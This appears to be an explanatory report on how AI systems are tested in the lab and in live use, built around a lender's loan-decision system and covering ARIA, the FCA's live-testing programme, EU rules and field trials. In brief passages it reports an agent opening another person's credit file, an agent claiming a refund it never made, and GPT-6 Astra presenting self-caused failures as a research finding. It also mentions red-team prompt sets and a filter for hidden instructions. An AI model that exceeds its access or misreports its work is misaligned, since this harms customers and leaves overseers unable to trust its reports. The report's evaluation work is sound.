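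AI graders are known to sometimes prefer whichever answer comes first, longer answers, or text that resembles their own. Testers can avoid the order bias by grading each answer separately, and reduce the preference for similar text by choosing a grader from a different family of models. Running the grader twice is a poor check on its accuracy. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes two small models whose scores were highly repeatable but agreed only weakly with those of a human panel.

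Narrow questions seem to help. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) discusses an earlier mental-health study in which graders used broad criteria and a ten-point scale, and agreed very little with people. The 2026 study therefore used yes-or-no questions about replies to people with signs of psychosis. The lender could likewise ask whether the application supports each reason in a refusal letter, rather than for a mark out of ten.

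Combining several graders is a less certain remedy, because a vote can cancel out only the mistakes that the graders don't share. The same paper cites a medical study in which three models together agreed with clinicians better than clinicians agreed with one another. In the comparison of clinical tools, however, a group of models had an average correlation with the specialists of −0.067, worse than either of the two better graders alone.

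### Testing the steps as well as the answer

A system that takes no actions of its own can also be right for the wrong reason, like the loan agent that opened somebody else's credit file. The lender's system might recommend refusing an applicant because it misread a letter, while the underwriters refuse the same applicant over missed payments. The decisions match, so the misreading goes unnoticed, and the next applicant could be refused a loan because of a similar mistake.

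Changi General Hospital has an application that summarises patients' medical reports and recommends follow-up checks under standard guidelines. The hospital first compared the final output with a medical expert's answer. Its tester in the pilot, Softserve, added two checks. It compared the facts the language model extracted with the correct ones, then ran those extracted facts through the guideline's decision tree to see what recommendation should follow. Ordinary programs could do both checks, which made the hospital less dependent on an AI grader. The checks also helped locate faults. If the extracted facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the error came after the extraction.

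IMDA says testers can examine a part of an application by running it alone, or by switching it off and seeing how the whole system's results change. If the lender switched off the filter that looks for hidden instructions and just as many attacks succeeded, the filter would be adding no protection against those attacks. Removing parts one at a time can also reveal interactions between them that don't appear when each part is tested alone.

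The right check on an agent's steps depends on how much freedom it has. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends checking the exact sequence of actions when an agent has a fixed procedure to follow. When an agent can choose its own steps, testers should check milestones, such as whether it updated the correct file. They should also compare what the agent did with what it claims to have done, since it might tell a customer that it has made a refund when it hasn't.

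These checks take more work and more access than testing the output alone. In four of the pilot's applications, testers had trouble because they couldn't trace what happened inside the application. A lender that buys its system should therefore ask for a contract that gives it access to these records.

### Three kinds of test on the same application

NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) combines three kinds of test. Under the *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing checks that an application does what it is supposed to do, adversarial testing (red teaming) puts it under stress, and field testing examines how people use it. Field testers know they are in a study and follow a set task, so field testing is more realistic than a scripted test but less realistic than a live one.

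Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The tasks were to discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals and plan journeys. These tasks stood in for more serious problems, and spoilers represented private or dangerous information. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives example results for three of the applications, using judgements from expert annotators, 51 adversarial testers and 19 field testers. It converts all these judgements to a scale from 0 to 10, on which a higher score means a greater risk that the application is unreliable or unfit for its task.

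| Application | Model testing | Adversarial testing | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The useful comparison is along each row, between different tests of the same application. A scripted test alone would have made the journey planner and the television guide look safer than the other tests did, and the meal planner look much worse. The figures don't show which application is best, because each did a different task and the scores have no margins of error.

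Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's results. Its users may have missed faults that the experts noticed, the application may perform poorly on scripted prompts, or the prompts may not have resembled real meal planning. The full report from NIST (2025) gives some support for the third reason. The script had eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and one was a request for the food "the more raw, the better". With so few prompts, chance could also explain part of the difference.

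Experts and users disagreed about the field tests too. Experts gave the meal planner a risk score of 3.56 and users gave it 2.03, but experts gave the television guide 3.58 and users gave it 5.00. User satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for expert review, and experts can overlook things that annoy users. In 111 of 964 judgements, the annotators couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules about what to reveal or withhold.

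A NIST official told GovCIO Media that future versions will let agencies and industries adjust the scores to the risks they are willing to accept. ARIA does not certify products, so somebody else has to decide whether a score of 2.80 is good enough. NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* in September 2026 to explain the components of an ARIA evaluation.

### Who sets the pass mark?

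The FCA received 67 responses in 2025 when it consulted on live AI testing in financial services. Its *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) records respondents asking whether 90% accuracy is enough compared with 95%, and whether a system must match people or do significantly better. The summary does not set a policy on either question.

The choice between a pass mark of 90% and 95% accuracy depends on the type of mistakes as well as their number. Suppose a wrong approval costs the lender £2,000 and a wrong refusal costs it £200 in lost profit. Per 100 applications, one system makes four wrong approvals and one wrong refusal, costing £8,200. Another makes one wrong approval and nine wrong refusals, costing £3,800. The lender would save money with the second system, which is only 90% accurate, but nine applicants would be wrongly refused a loan.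 The lender's accounts leave out most of the harm to those applicants, so the lender has a weak claim to set the pass mark alone. Regulators can set a minimum, and the lender can consult groups that represent borrowers.

IMDA leaves the pass mark to each organisation, within any legal limits, but recommends setting it before the test so that nobody can move it to suit the result. The organisation may change the mark afterwards if it can justify doing so, for instance because it has added another safeguard. For severe or irreversible harms, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", under which a single failure means fixing the system and testing it again. IMDA acknowledges that a system that passes may still fail in use, so the lender also needs to decide how many failure-free tests to require.

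Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, uses both approaches. It has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing replies, and its default pass mark is 95% safe responses. An application tested on the whole set could therefore pass with 80 unsafe replies. This is less worrying given that most members of the public don't attack chatbots, and that even a single failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialist advice, requires investigation.

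Where no absolute standard exists, IMDA suggests comparing the application with people, similar products or an earlier version of itself. For a new kind of application, it also allows a pass mark based on a quick sample test. This is the weakest basis, because the sample test measures what the system can do, which may be less than its users need.

Comparing the system with people requires testing both on the same cases. Suppose loan officers working without the system decided the lender's 2,000 test applications and got 120 wrong, or 6%. The system got 60 wrong, or 3%. Even if the lender treats these as separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.7 to 4.3 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. One firm told the FCA that people expect AI to be perfect or nearly perfect, even where no human could be. If the lender rejected its system only because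 it fell short of that standard, it would keep a process that makes twice as many mistakes.

Even if the system does better than the officers overall, it may do far worse for some groups. It was wrong about 20% of self-employed applicants, for example, and the officers might be wrong about only 6%. An officer's repeated mistake also affects only the applicants that officer sees, whereas a fault in the system can affect everyone who applies. The lender therefore has reason to require the system to do at least as well as its officers for each large group of applicants, and clearly better overall. Because officers will make the final decisions, the lender also needs to know whether they decide better with the system than without it.

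## How is an AI system tested live?

The lender has to let loan officers use the system on real applications to find out whether they decide better with it than without it. It can limit the harm from mistakes by testing in stages, starting with one where nobody acts on the system's recommendations. Its plan might look like this.

| Stage | Who is exposed | What the lender measures | What would stop it |
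|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | 2,000 applicants, whose decisions don't change | Wrong recommendations, delays, breakdowns | An error rate above 5% |
| Small supervised release | 200 applicants and five officers | How officers use the advice, time per case | A wrong decision that gets past a second check |
| Randomised comparison | 5,300 applicants with the system and 5,300 without | Wrong final decisions in each group | Evidence that officers do worse with the system |
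| Wider release | A tenth of applicants, then a quarter, half and nearly all | Errors in a weekly sample, complaints, missed repayments | 12 or more errors in a weekly sample of 200 |

The lender would stop the trial at any stage if the system disclosed one applicant's details to another. The lender should write these rules down beforehand, because managers who have spent months on a system will be tempted to explain away a week of bad results.

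### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system processes each new application as it arrives, but its recommendation goes into a log instead of onto the loan officer's screen. This can reveal problems that the test on past applications could not, such as a Monday-morning rush that slows the system or software that drops the second page of a letter.

Officers decide every application anyway, so the lender can compare their decisions with the system's. Suppose they disagree on 110 of 2,000 applications. Two senior underwriters review all 110 and find the system wrong in 48 and the officer wrong in 62. The system's error rate would then be 2.4%, not counting cases where both made the same mistake. To estimate those, the underwriters also check 600 of the 1,890 agreements, chosen at random, and find 6 shared mistakes. There are probably about 19 in all, which raises the system's error rate to 3.3%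 and the officers' to 4.0%. (The officers got 6% wrong in the earlier test, perhaps because they couldn't phone the applicants.) Allowing for chance in the sample, the system's rate is between about 2.8% and 4.4%. Checking these 710 cases takes each underwriter about 59 hours, compared with 167 for all 2,000.

Shadow mode doesn't change any applicant's decision, but the privacy rules on applicants' letters still apply. An agent that writes to applicants with questions won't get replies in shadow mode, so the lender can test only its first step. Shadow mode also can't show what officers will do with the advice once they see it.

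### A small supervised release

Next, five officers see the system's recommendations for 200 applicants, and a senior underwriter checks each decision before the lender sends it. Each officer might record a decision before seeing the recommendation and another afterwards. The lender can then count how often the advice turned a wrong decision into a right one, and how often it did the reverse. Recording a decision first may make officers more independent of the advice than they would be in ordinary use.

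With an error rate of about 3%, only about six of the 200 recommendations will be wrong. If officers catch four of the six, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from 30% to 90%, which is too wide to be much use. This stage is better for finding practical faults, such as a screen that hides the reason for a recommendation.

The lender can also use the live test to practise stopping the system, since the stop procedure needs testing too. It should switch the system off on an ordinary day, time how long officers take to return to the old process, and check that it can list every application the system has handled.

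### A randomised comparison

The lender can have a computer assign each application at random, half to be decided with the system's advice and half without. Senior underwriters then judge the final decisions without knowing which group, or arm, each came from. Random assignment avoids two problems. If the lender instead gave the system to all its officers and compared this spring's errors with last spring's, any improvement might come from a change in the applicants. If it let officers volunteer to use the system, the volunteers might already be better at the job.

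Shadow mode put the officers' own error rate at 4%. If the lender wants to detect a fall to 3%, the number of applications it needs in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the error rate without the system and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With p₁ = 0.04 and p₂ = 0.03,

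n = 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0291) / 0.0001, or about 5,300.

The two arms together need 10,600 applications. If the lender receives 2,000 a month, the trial will last a little over five months. Judging the decisions will take each underwriter about 880 hours. The lender would expect about 212 wrong decisions in one arm and 159 in the other.

Smaller improvements take many more applications to detect because the formula squares the size of the improvement. Detecting a fall from 4% to 2% takes about 1,100 applications in each arm, but detecting a fall from 4% to 3.5% takes about 22,700. With 80% power, one trial in five would miss a real fall to 3%, so an inconclusive result is not evidence that the system makes no difference. Raising the power to 90% takes about 7,100 applications in each arm.

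If the lender assigns individual applications to the arms, an officer may learn something from the system's advice on one case and apply it to a later case handled without the system, which makes the arms more alike. The lender could assign whole officers instead, but decisions by the same officer resemble one another, so each one adds less information. If each officer handles 100 applications and the correlation between errors by the same officer is only 0.01, the lender must multiply the sample by 1 + 99 × 0.01, or about 2, which brings it to about 10,500 applications in each arm.

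### Looking at the results early

Few managers will wait five months without looking at the results. Looking is harmless, but stopping the test as soon as the system seems better makes a false positive more likely, because each look with an ordinary significance test is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 how quickly the chance of a false positive grows with repeated looks when the treatment makes no difference.

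| Equally spaced looks at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Suppose the lender plans to look at the results five times during the trial. At the first look, each arm has 1,090 applications, and officers have made 46 wrong decisions without the system and 28 with it. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.03, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the system made no difference. The error rate is 4.2% without the system and 2.6% with it, which looks like a bigger improvement than the lender hoped for. Trials that stop early on a result like this tend to exaggerate the benefit, because they are more likely to stop when chance has made the system look better than it is.

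Group sequential methods correct the false-positive rate by fixing the schedule of looks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each look. Under the two common versions, with five looks, the lender would stop and declare a difference only if the p-value fell below these limits.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
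| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Under either method, the result at the first look isn't strong enough to stop the trial. Pocock's limits make an early finish more likely, but the trial may need up to about 6,500 applications in each arm to keep its 80% power. O'Brien–Fleming needs at most about 5,450, hardly more than a trial with no early looks. It seems the better choice for the lender, which has little reason to hurry. A version of the betting method that Zhou and colleagues used for audits would let the lender check the result after every application, but it usually needs a larger sample.

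The lender should accept weaker evidence when the system seems to be doing harm, because pausing a good system by mistake loses some time, whereas continuing with a bad one means more wrong decisions about people. The lender might pause the trial whenever an ordinary 5% significance test shows officers doing worse with the system. If it checked the results five times, this rule would wrongly pause the trial about 7% of the time when the system made no difference.

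### Wider release

A successful trial justifies extending the system, but the lender can do so gradually. It might permanently keep about 5% of applications, again chosen at random, out of the system. If errors rise in both groups, the applications have probably become harder. If errors rise only among the applications the system handles, the system is the likelier cause.

For the weekly check, underwriters judge 200 random decisions. At an error rate of 3%, they would expect six errors. They would see 12 or more, enough to raise the alarm, in about one week in fifty, or roughly one false alarm a year. If the true rate doubled to 6%, each weekly check would have a slightly better than even chance of raising the alarm. A smaller rise could go unnoticed for months, though a lender with more applicants could check more decisions.

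Wider release is also the first stage with enough cases to provide much evidence about rare failures. At 24,000 applications a year, a year without a disclosure would support a rate below about 1 in 8,000, which is still not enough to show that the system meets the lender's limit of 1 in 10,000. During this stage, the lender must keep enough trained officers to return to the old process, because it can't carry out its stop procedure without them.

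### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) AI Live Testing programme helps firms move from trials on their own data to real customers. It is separate from the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, which gives firms computing power and synthetic data for earlier experiments. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* divides participation into three phases.

- Discovery: the firm and the FCA discuss what the system is for, how it works, who oversees it and what could go wrong. They agree on the main risks and on safeguards for the live period.
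- Framework validation: the FCA examines the firm's plans for testing before and after release, including its monitoring and guardrails, and judges how well they address those risks.
- System testing: the firm runs the system in the live market and monitors it against the agreed risks and measures. The firm and the FCA then evaluate the findings together.

An outside company, Advai, gives technical support throughout, but the firm carries out the testing itself. The terms do not require a randomised comparison or any other control group. The lender could learn from monitoring alone that 3% of its decisions were wrong, but not whether its officers would have done better without the system.

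To join, a firm needs a well-developed working version of a system that matters to financial services, with plans to deploy it within a few months. It must have identified the system's risks and done some testing, and it must be able to show how it would test for those risks live. It must also show that governance principles influenced the design, and agree to share its findings with the FCA and Advai. Systems for purposes such as marketing or human resources may not qualify. The FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) called for "effective" testing before a firm applied, but the revised terms require only "some". The written requirement is now weaker, although the FCA can still turn away a firm whose tests are poor. It can also suspend or end a firm's participation at any time.

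The proposal uses lending as its illustration. A lender has built or bought a model that helps it to make credit decisions, or to estimate how much money to set aside for bad loans. The FCA suggests that the lender might measure

- approval rates and how approvals are distributed
- interest rates and loan terms for different demographic groups and regions
- lending to small businesses
- default rates in good and bad economic times
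- how the lender reaches individual decisions, and how confident it is that they are reasonable or fair.

To limit the risk, the lender could cap the volume of loans during the test, use historical data as well, or add human oversight, with people reviewing and approving the model's outputs and a "stop button" procedure for when problems emerged. These measures are sensible, but the illustration doesn't give a number for the loan cap or for how bad a result should trigger the stop button, so each firm has to settle both with the FCA. A lender also cannot observe defaults in both a boom and a recession during a test of about six months, so it would have to rely on historical data for those and assume that past borrowers resemble present ones.

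The first cohort began work in October 2025. The FCA lists its seven members as Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. Many of their systems concern retail financial services. Applications for the second cohort ran from 19 January to 2 March 2026, and the FCA (2026) later announced the chosen firms. It had planned for each cohort to have roughly five to ten firms, both large and small.

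A firm that takes part can get regulatory support from the FCA, which may include individual guidance or a waiver or modification of particular rules, but taking part does not certify its system. The FCA calls the programme exploratory and says that it does not cover auditing, technical certification or compliance with other frameworks. In ICAEW's terms, the programme lacks the written conclusion that an assurance engagement needs, because the FCA does not promise the public an opinion on each system. A bank that advertised its participation as proof of safety would therefore give false assurance.

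The FCA planned to publish an evaluation of the programme in spring 2026, but it extended the pilot because live testing can take months, and moved the report to the end of 2026. The FCA's proposed measures of success include how many firms applied and tested models, and any evidence of good outcomes for consumers. The number of firms measures only the programme's popularity. Evidence about consumers would be far more useful to the next lender, particularly if the report also described systems that firms had to withdraw.

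### What firms said and what the FCA found

Of the 67 responses to the proposal, only 15 came from firms that the FCA regulates. The rest came from consultancies, AI companies, universities and others, some of which would gain business from more testing. Respondents generally welcomed the programme. Many firms had built systems that worked in trials but never reached customers, partly because the firms were unsure how existing rules applied.

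Respondents said that tests before release were not enough, because a system can behave very differently in use than in validation, and its performance can become erratic as real data moves away from the training data. A few pointed out that firms often evaluate a model alone and then connect it to others in a chain of agents without testing how they interact. Some wanted firms to monitor outcomes more closely than the model itself, by tracking who gets accepted, refused or flagged. This would suit a lender, for example, because it can count its own refusals even if a supplier updates the model without telling it.

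Other proposals would be harder to carry out. Some respondents suggested that consistently good results might provide enough assurance even when nobody can explain in detail how a model works internally. That is reasonable for claims about average performance, but less convincing for an applicant who wants to know why they were refused, or for rare failures that a live test is too small to find. A few respondents wanted to simulate a crisis, such as a market shock, because one may not occur during a six-month test.

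A few firms also asked for a "safe harbour", under which the regulator would respond proportionately to firms that shared their failures. Without one, a firm has an incentive to enter its safest system and keep quiet about the others. But a promise of lenient treatment could weaken protection for customers harmed by a test, so it would have to leave their right to redress intact. The FCA mostly described support for these views with words like "some" and "many" rather than counts.

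In June 2026 the FCA said it would publish good and poor practice on questions such as how firms test models and monitor outcomes. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed on 19 October, drawing on AI Live Testing, the Supercharged Sandbox and the FCA's supervision of firms. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the guidance's three main subjects are the treatment of customers (especially vulnerable ones), governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The guidance explains how existing rules apply to AI and adds no new ones.

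Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, reports that the FCA found gaps in monitoring, weak oversight and unclear accountability, and that governance was lagging behind the use of AI. These problems make one another worse, since an alarm from the weekly sample is useless if nobody is responsible for responding to it. In Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers warn of enforcement over failings that the FCA has detected at more than 200 companies. The failings therefore seem widespread, but the count doesn't show how serious they are. Latham & Watkins also expects closer supervision and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the FCA's examples and keep evidence of how they meet its expectations.

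### The EU's rules for testing in real-world conditions

AI Live Testing is voluntary, and its terms do not require firms to get customers' consent before joining, although other laws may. The European Union's AI Act is stricter. To try its system on applicants in France before putting it into service there, the lender would have to follow Articles 60 and 61, which cover live tests of high-risk systems outside official regulatory sandboxes.

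The lender would first write a plan describing the test's aims, methods, population, location, duration and monitoring. It would submit the plan to the national market surveillance authority, which for a lender is normally the financial supervisor. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the Act treats the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. This spares firms indefinite delay, but a test on the public can therefore begin without an official having assessed it. The lender would also have to register the test.

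Article 61 requires each applicant's informed consent before the test. The lender must explain the test's purpose, its likely length and any inconvenience, and tell applicants how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded. It must date and record the consent and give the applicant a copy. Applicants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can ask the lender to delete their personal data. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would make the test impossible, but the test must have no negative effect on the people involved and the tester must delete their data afterwards.

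The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The lender can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the lender must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions, so it needs a way to reconsider refusals. After a serious incident, the lender must report to the authority and reduce the danger immediately. If it can't reduce the danger, it must suspend or end the test. It remains liable for any damage.

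A test that meets the conditions does not count as putting the system into service, so the lender can collect evidence before meeting all the Act's requirements for release. The Act scheduled both articles to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed the main duties on high-risk systems to December 2027, but those duties are in a different chapter, so the rules on testing appear to have kept their original date.

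Consent and the time limit both affect the trial's design. With 2,000 applications a month, the lender's randomised comparison would just fit into six months. If a third of applicants refused to take part, it would take about eight months, so the lender would need an extension. Those who agreed might also differ from those who refused, for example by being more confident of getting a loan. Random assignment would still keep the comparison fair, but the result would apply most directly to applicants who consent.

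## Do results from the laboratory hold up in use?

The lender could skip its five-month randomised comparison if the test on past applications reliably predicted how well officers would decide with the system's help. Studies in medicine and programming suggest that the lender can't rely on this. In Swedish breast screening, the benefits expected from earlier tests largely appeared in practice. Elsewhere, much of the expected gain was lost between the system's output and the outcome people wanted.

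### How people ask and what they do with the answer

The widest gap appeared when members of the public used chatbots to decide what to do about medical symptoms. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study, run from Oxford, of 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

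Each participant dealt with one or two scenarios. A computer assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search and their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, 60 times each. On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

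The transcripts show where the models' knowledge went missing.

| Model | Names a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentions one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The drop from the first column to the second came largely from what people typed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important details, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

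Participants then left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better at picking out the correct suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

The usual tests before release would not have predicted this. Bean, Payne and colleagues took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several scenarios a model scored over 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and did poorly in different scenarios from real people. Simulation, the most common kind of test in Singapore's pilot, can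 reveal faults, but this result is a good reason not to use it to predict how well people will do.

The study's main weakness is that participants were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms they didn't have. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it worse. Although the study included human users, it was still a laboratory study, so it shows only part of the difference between testing and use.

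The lender's test on past applications already accounts for the first kind of loss, because real applicants wrote the letters, with whatever omissions they made. It doesn't account for the second kind, because a loan officer, though better trained than a member of the public, still has to decide which of the system's recommendations to believe.

### A fixed place in the work

Breast screening in Sweden avoided both problems. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, commercial software scored each scan in the AI group for risk from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 scans, The ASCO Post reports.

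*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final trial results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or ordinary screening. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

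| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was not much worse than screening without AI, allowing for up to 20% more interval cancers. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed. But the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not establish that AI "cuts" them by 12%, as AusDoc reported in its headline.

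Earlier results from the same trial were more clear-cut. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that 29% more cancers were detected and that radiologists had 44% less reading work. The saving in work follows almost directly from the design, since most scans needed one reader instead of two. The extra detections are harder to interpret. The published rates imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI (338 against 262), but that there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds (82 against 93). Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next round, and some may have been growing too slowly ever to do harm. The trial would need a longer follow-up to tell these apart.

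In use, the mammography software did roughly what its developers had built it to do. A likely reason is that the task hardly changed. The software scored mammograms both in development and in the clinic, patients did not have to phrase questions, and a rule decided what happened after each score. The evidence covers one country and one product, Transpara version 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). A hospital that used the same software without the rule for who reads which mammograms would be running a different system.

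### Different people and different tasks

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected to save time, and afterwards they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, so a survey alone would have given the wrong result.

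Other programmers did benefit, even from older tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised trials of 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those with access to an assistant that suggested code as they typed completed 26% more tasks (95% interval about 6% to 46%). Both findings could be right. The company trials covered a much broader group of programmers, whereas METR's participants already knew their projects so well that AI had less to offer. The company trials also counted completed tasks, while METR measured time because task counts can rise if people split their work into smaller pieces.

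METR (2026) then repeated its experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 of the same programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the data in the second and third rows unreliable, even though they appear to show a reversal. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

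The missing people and tasks were probably those with the most to gain, so METR thinks its estimates are too low and that programmers were likely benefiting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this in the same data. Tasks took 6% less time with AI overall, but 12% less where the programmer had predicted a substantial saving. The lender has one advantage, because its officers don't choose which applications arrive. If a computer assigns every application, officers can't keep the difficult letters out of the trial, though they could still put off the ones they have to decide alone.

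Two models that look equal on benchmarks can also perform differently on real work. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were almost level at the top of an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch also tested them and four other models on its own staff's work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. None of the six models met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

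Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch's previous round, held in October, which had 11 tasks, including designing graphics, researching data centres and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, had its own workspace and Google account, and made one attempt at each task without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each on the work, although GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead on the index.

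The percentages refer to items on a marking sheet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that a manager would still reject or send back an output scoring 65%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. The models being tested did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. Clearly defined work is also easier to grade automatically, so benchmarks contain more of it.

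Very different results on two or three tasks could account for the whole 17-point gap if the November round had about as many tasks as October's. Epoch's staff also wrote the tasks and marking sheets for their own purposes, so a law firm or a lender might rank the models in the opposite order. The lender therefore has reason to run its own comparison rather than rely on Epoch's.

### Measures that stop short of the outcome

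Schwartz and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure only a system's immediate output. A trial can measure the longer-term results of using the system, but only if the researchers choose an outcome far enough beyond that output.

Two studies of the same clinics in Nairobi illustrate the difference. Penda Health runs primary care clinics where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years' training rather than a full medical degree. Its tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI model to check the officer's electronic notes during the visit and warn of possible mistakes. OpenAI and Penda published the first study in July 2025. It covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. Physicians judged what counted as an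 error. Robert Korom of Penda and colleagues estimate in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) that the tool could prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda alone. All the clinicians they surveyed thought it improved their care.

These results were promising, but they came from the company that made the model and the company that ran the clinics, and they did not show whether patients got better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, enrolled 9,691 patients, and had experts decide whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

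| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times those without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Before adjustment, failure was slightly more common with the tool. The results probably differ because the two groups of officers were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without. Neither result shows a clear difference, and the plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

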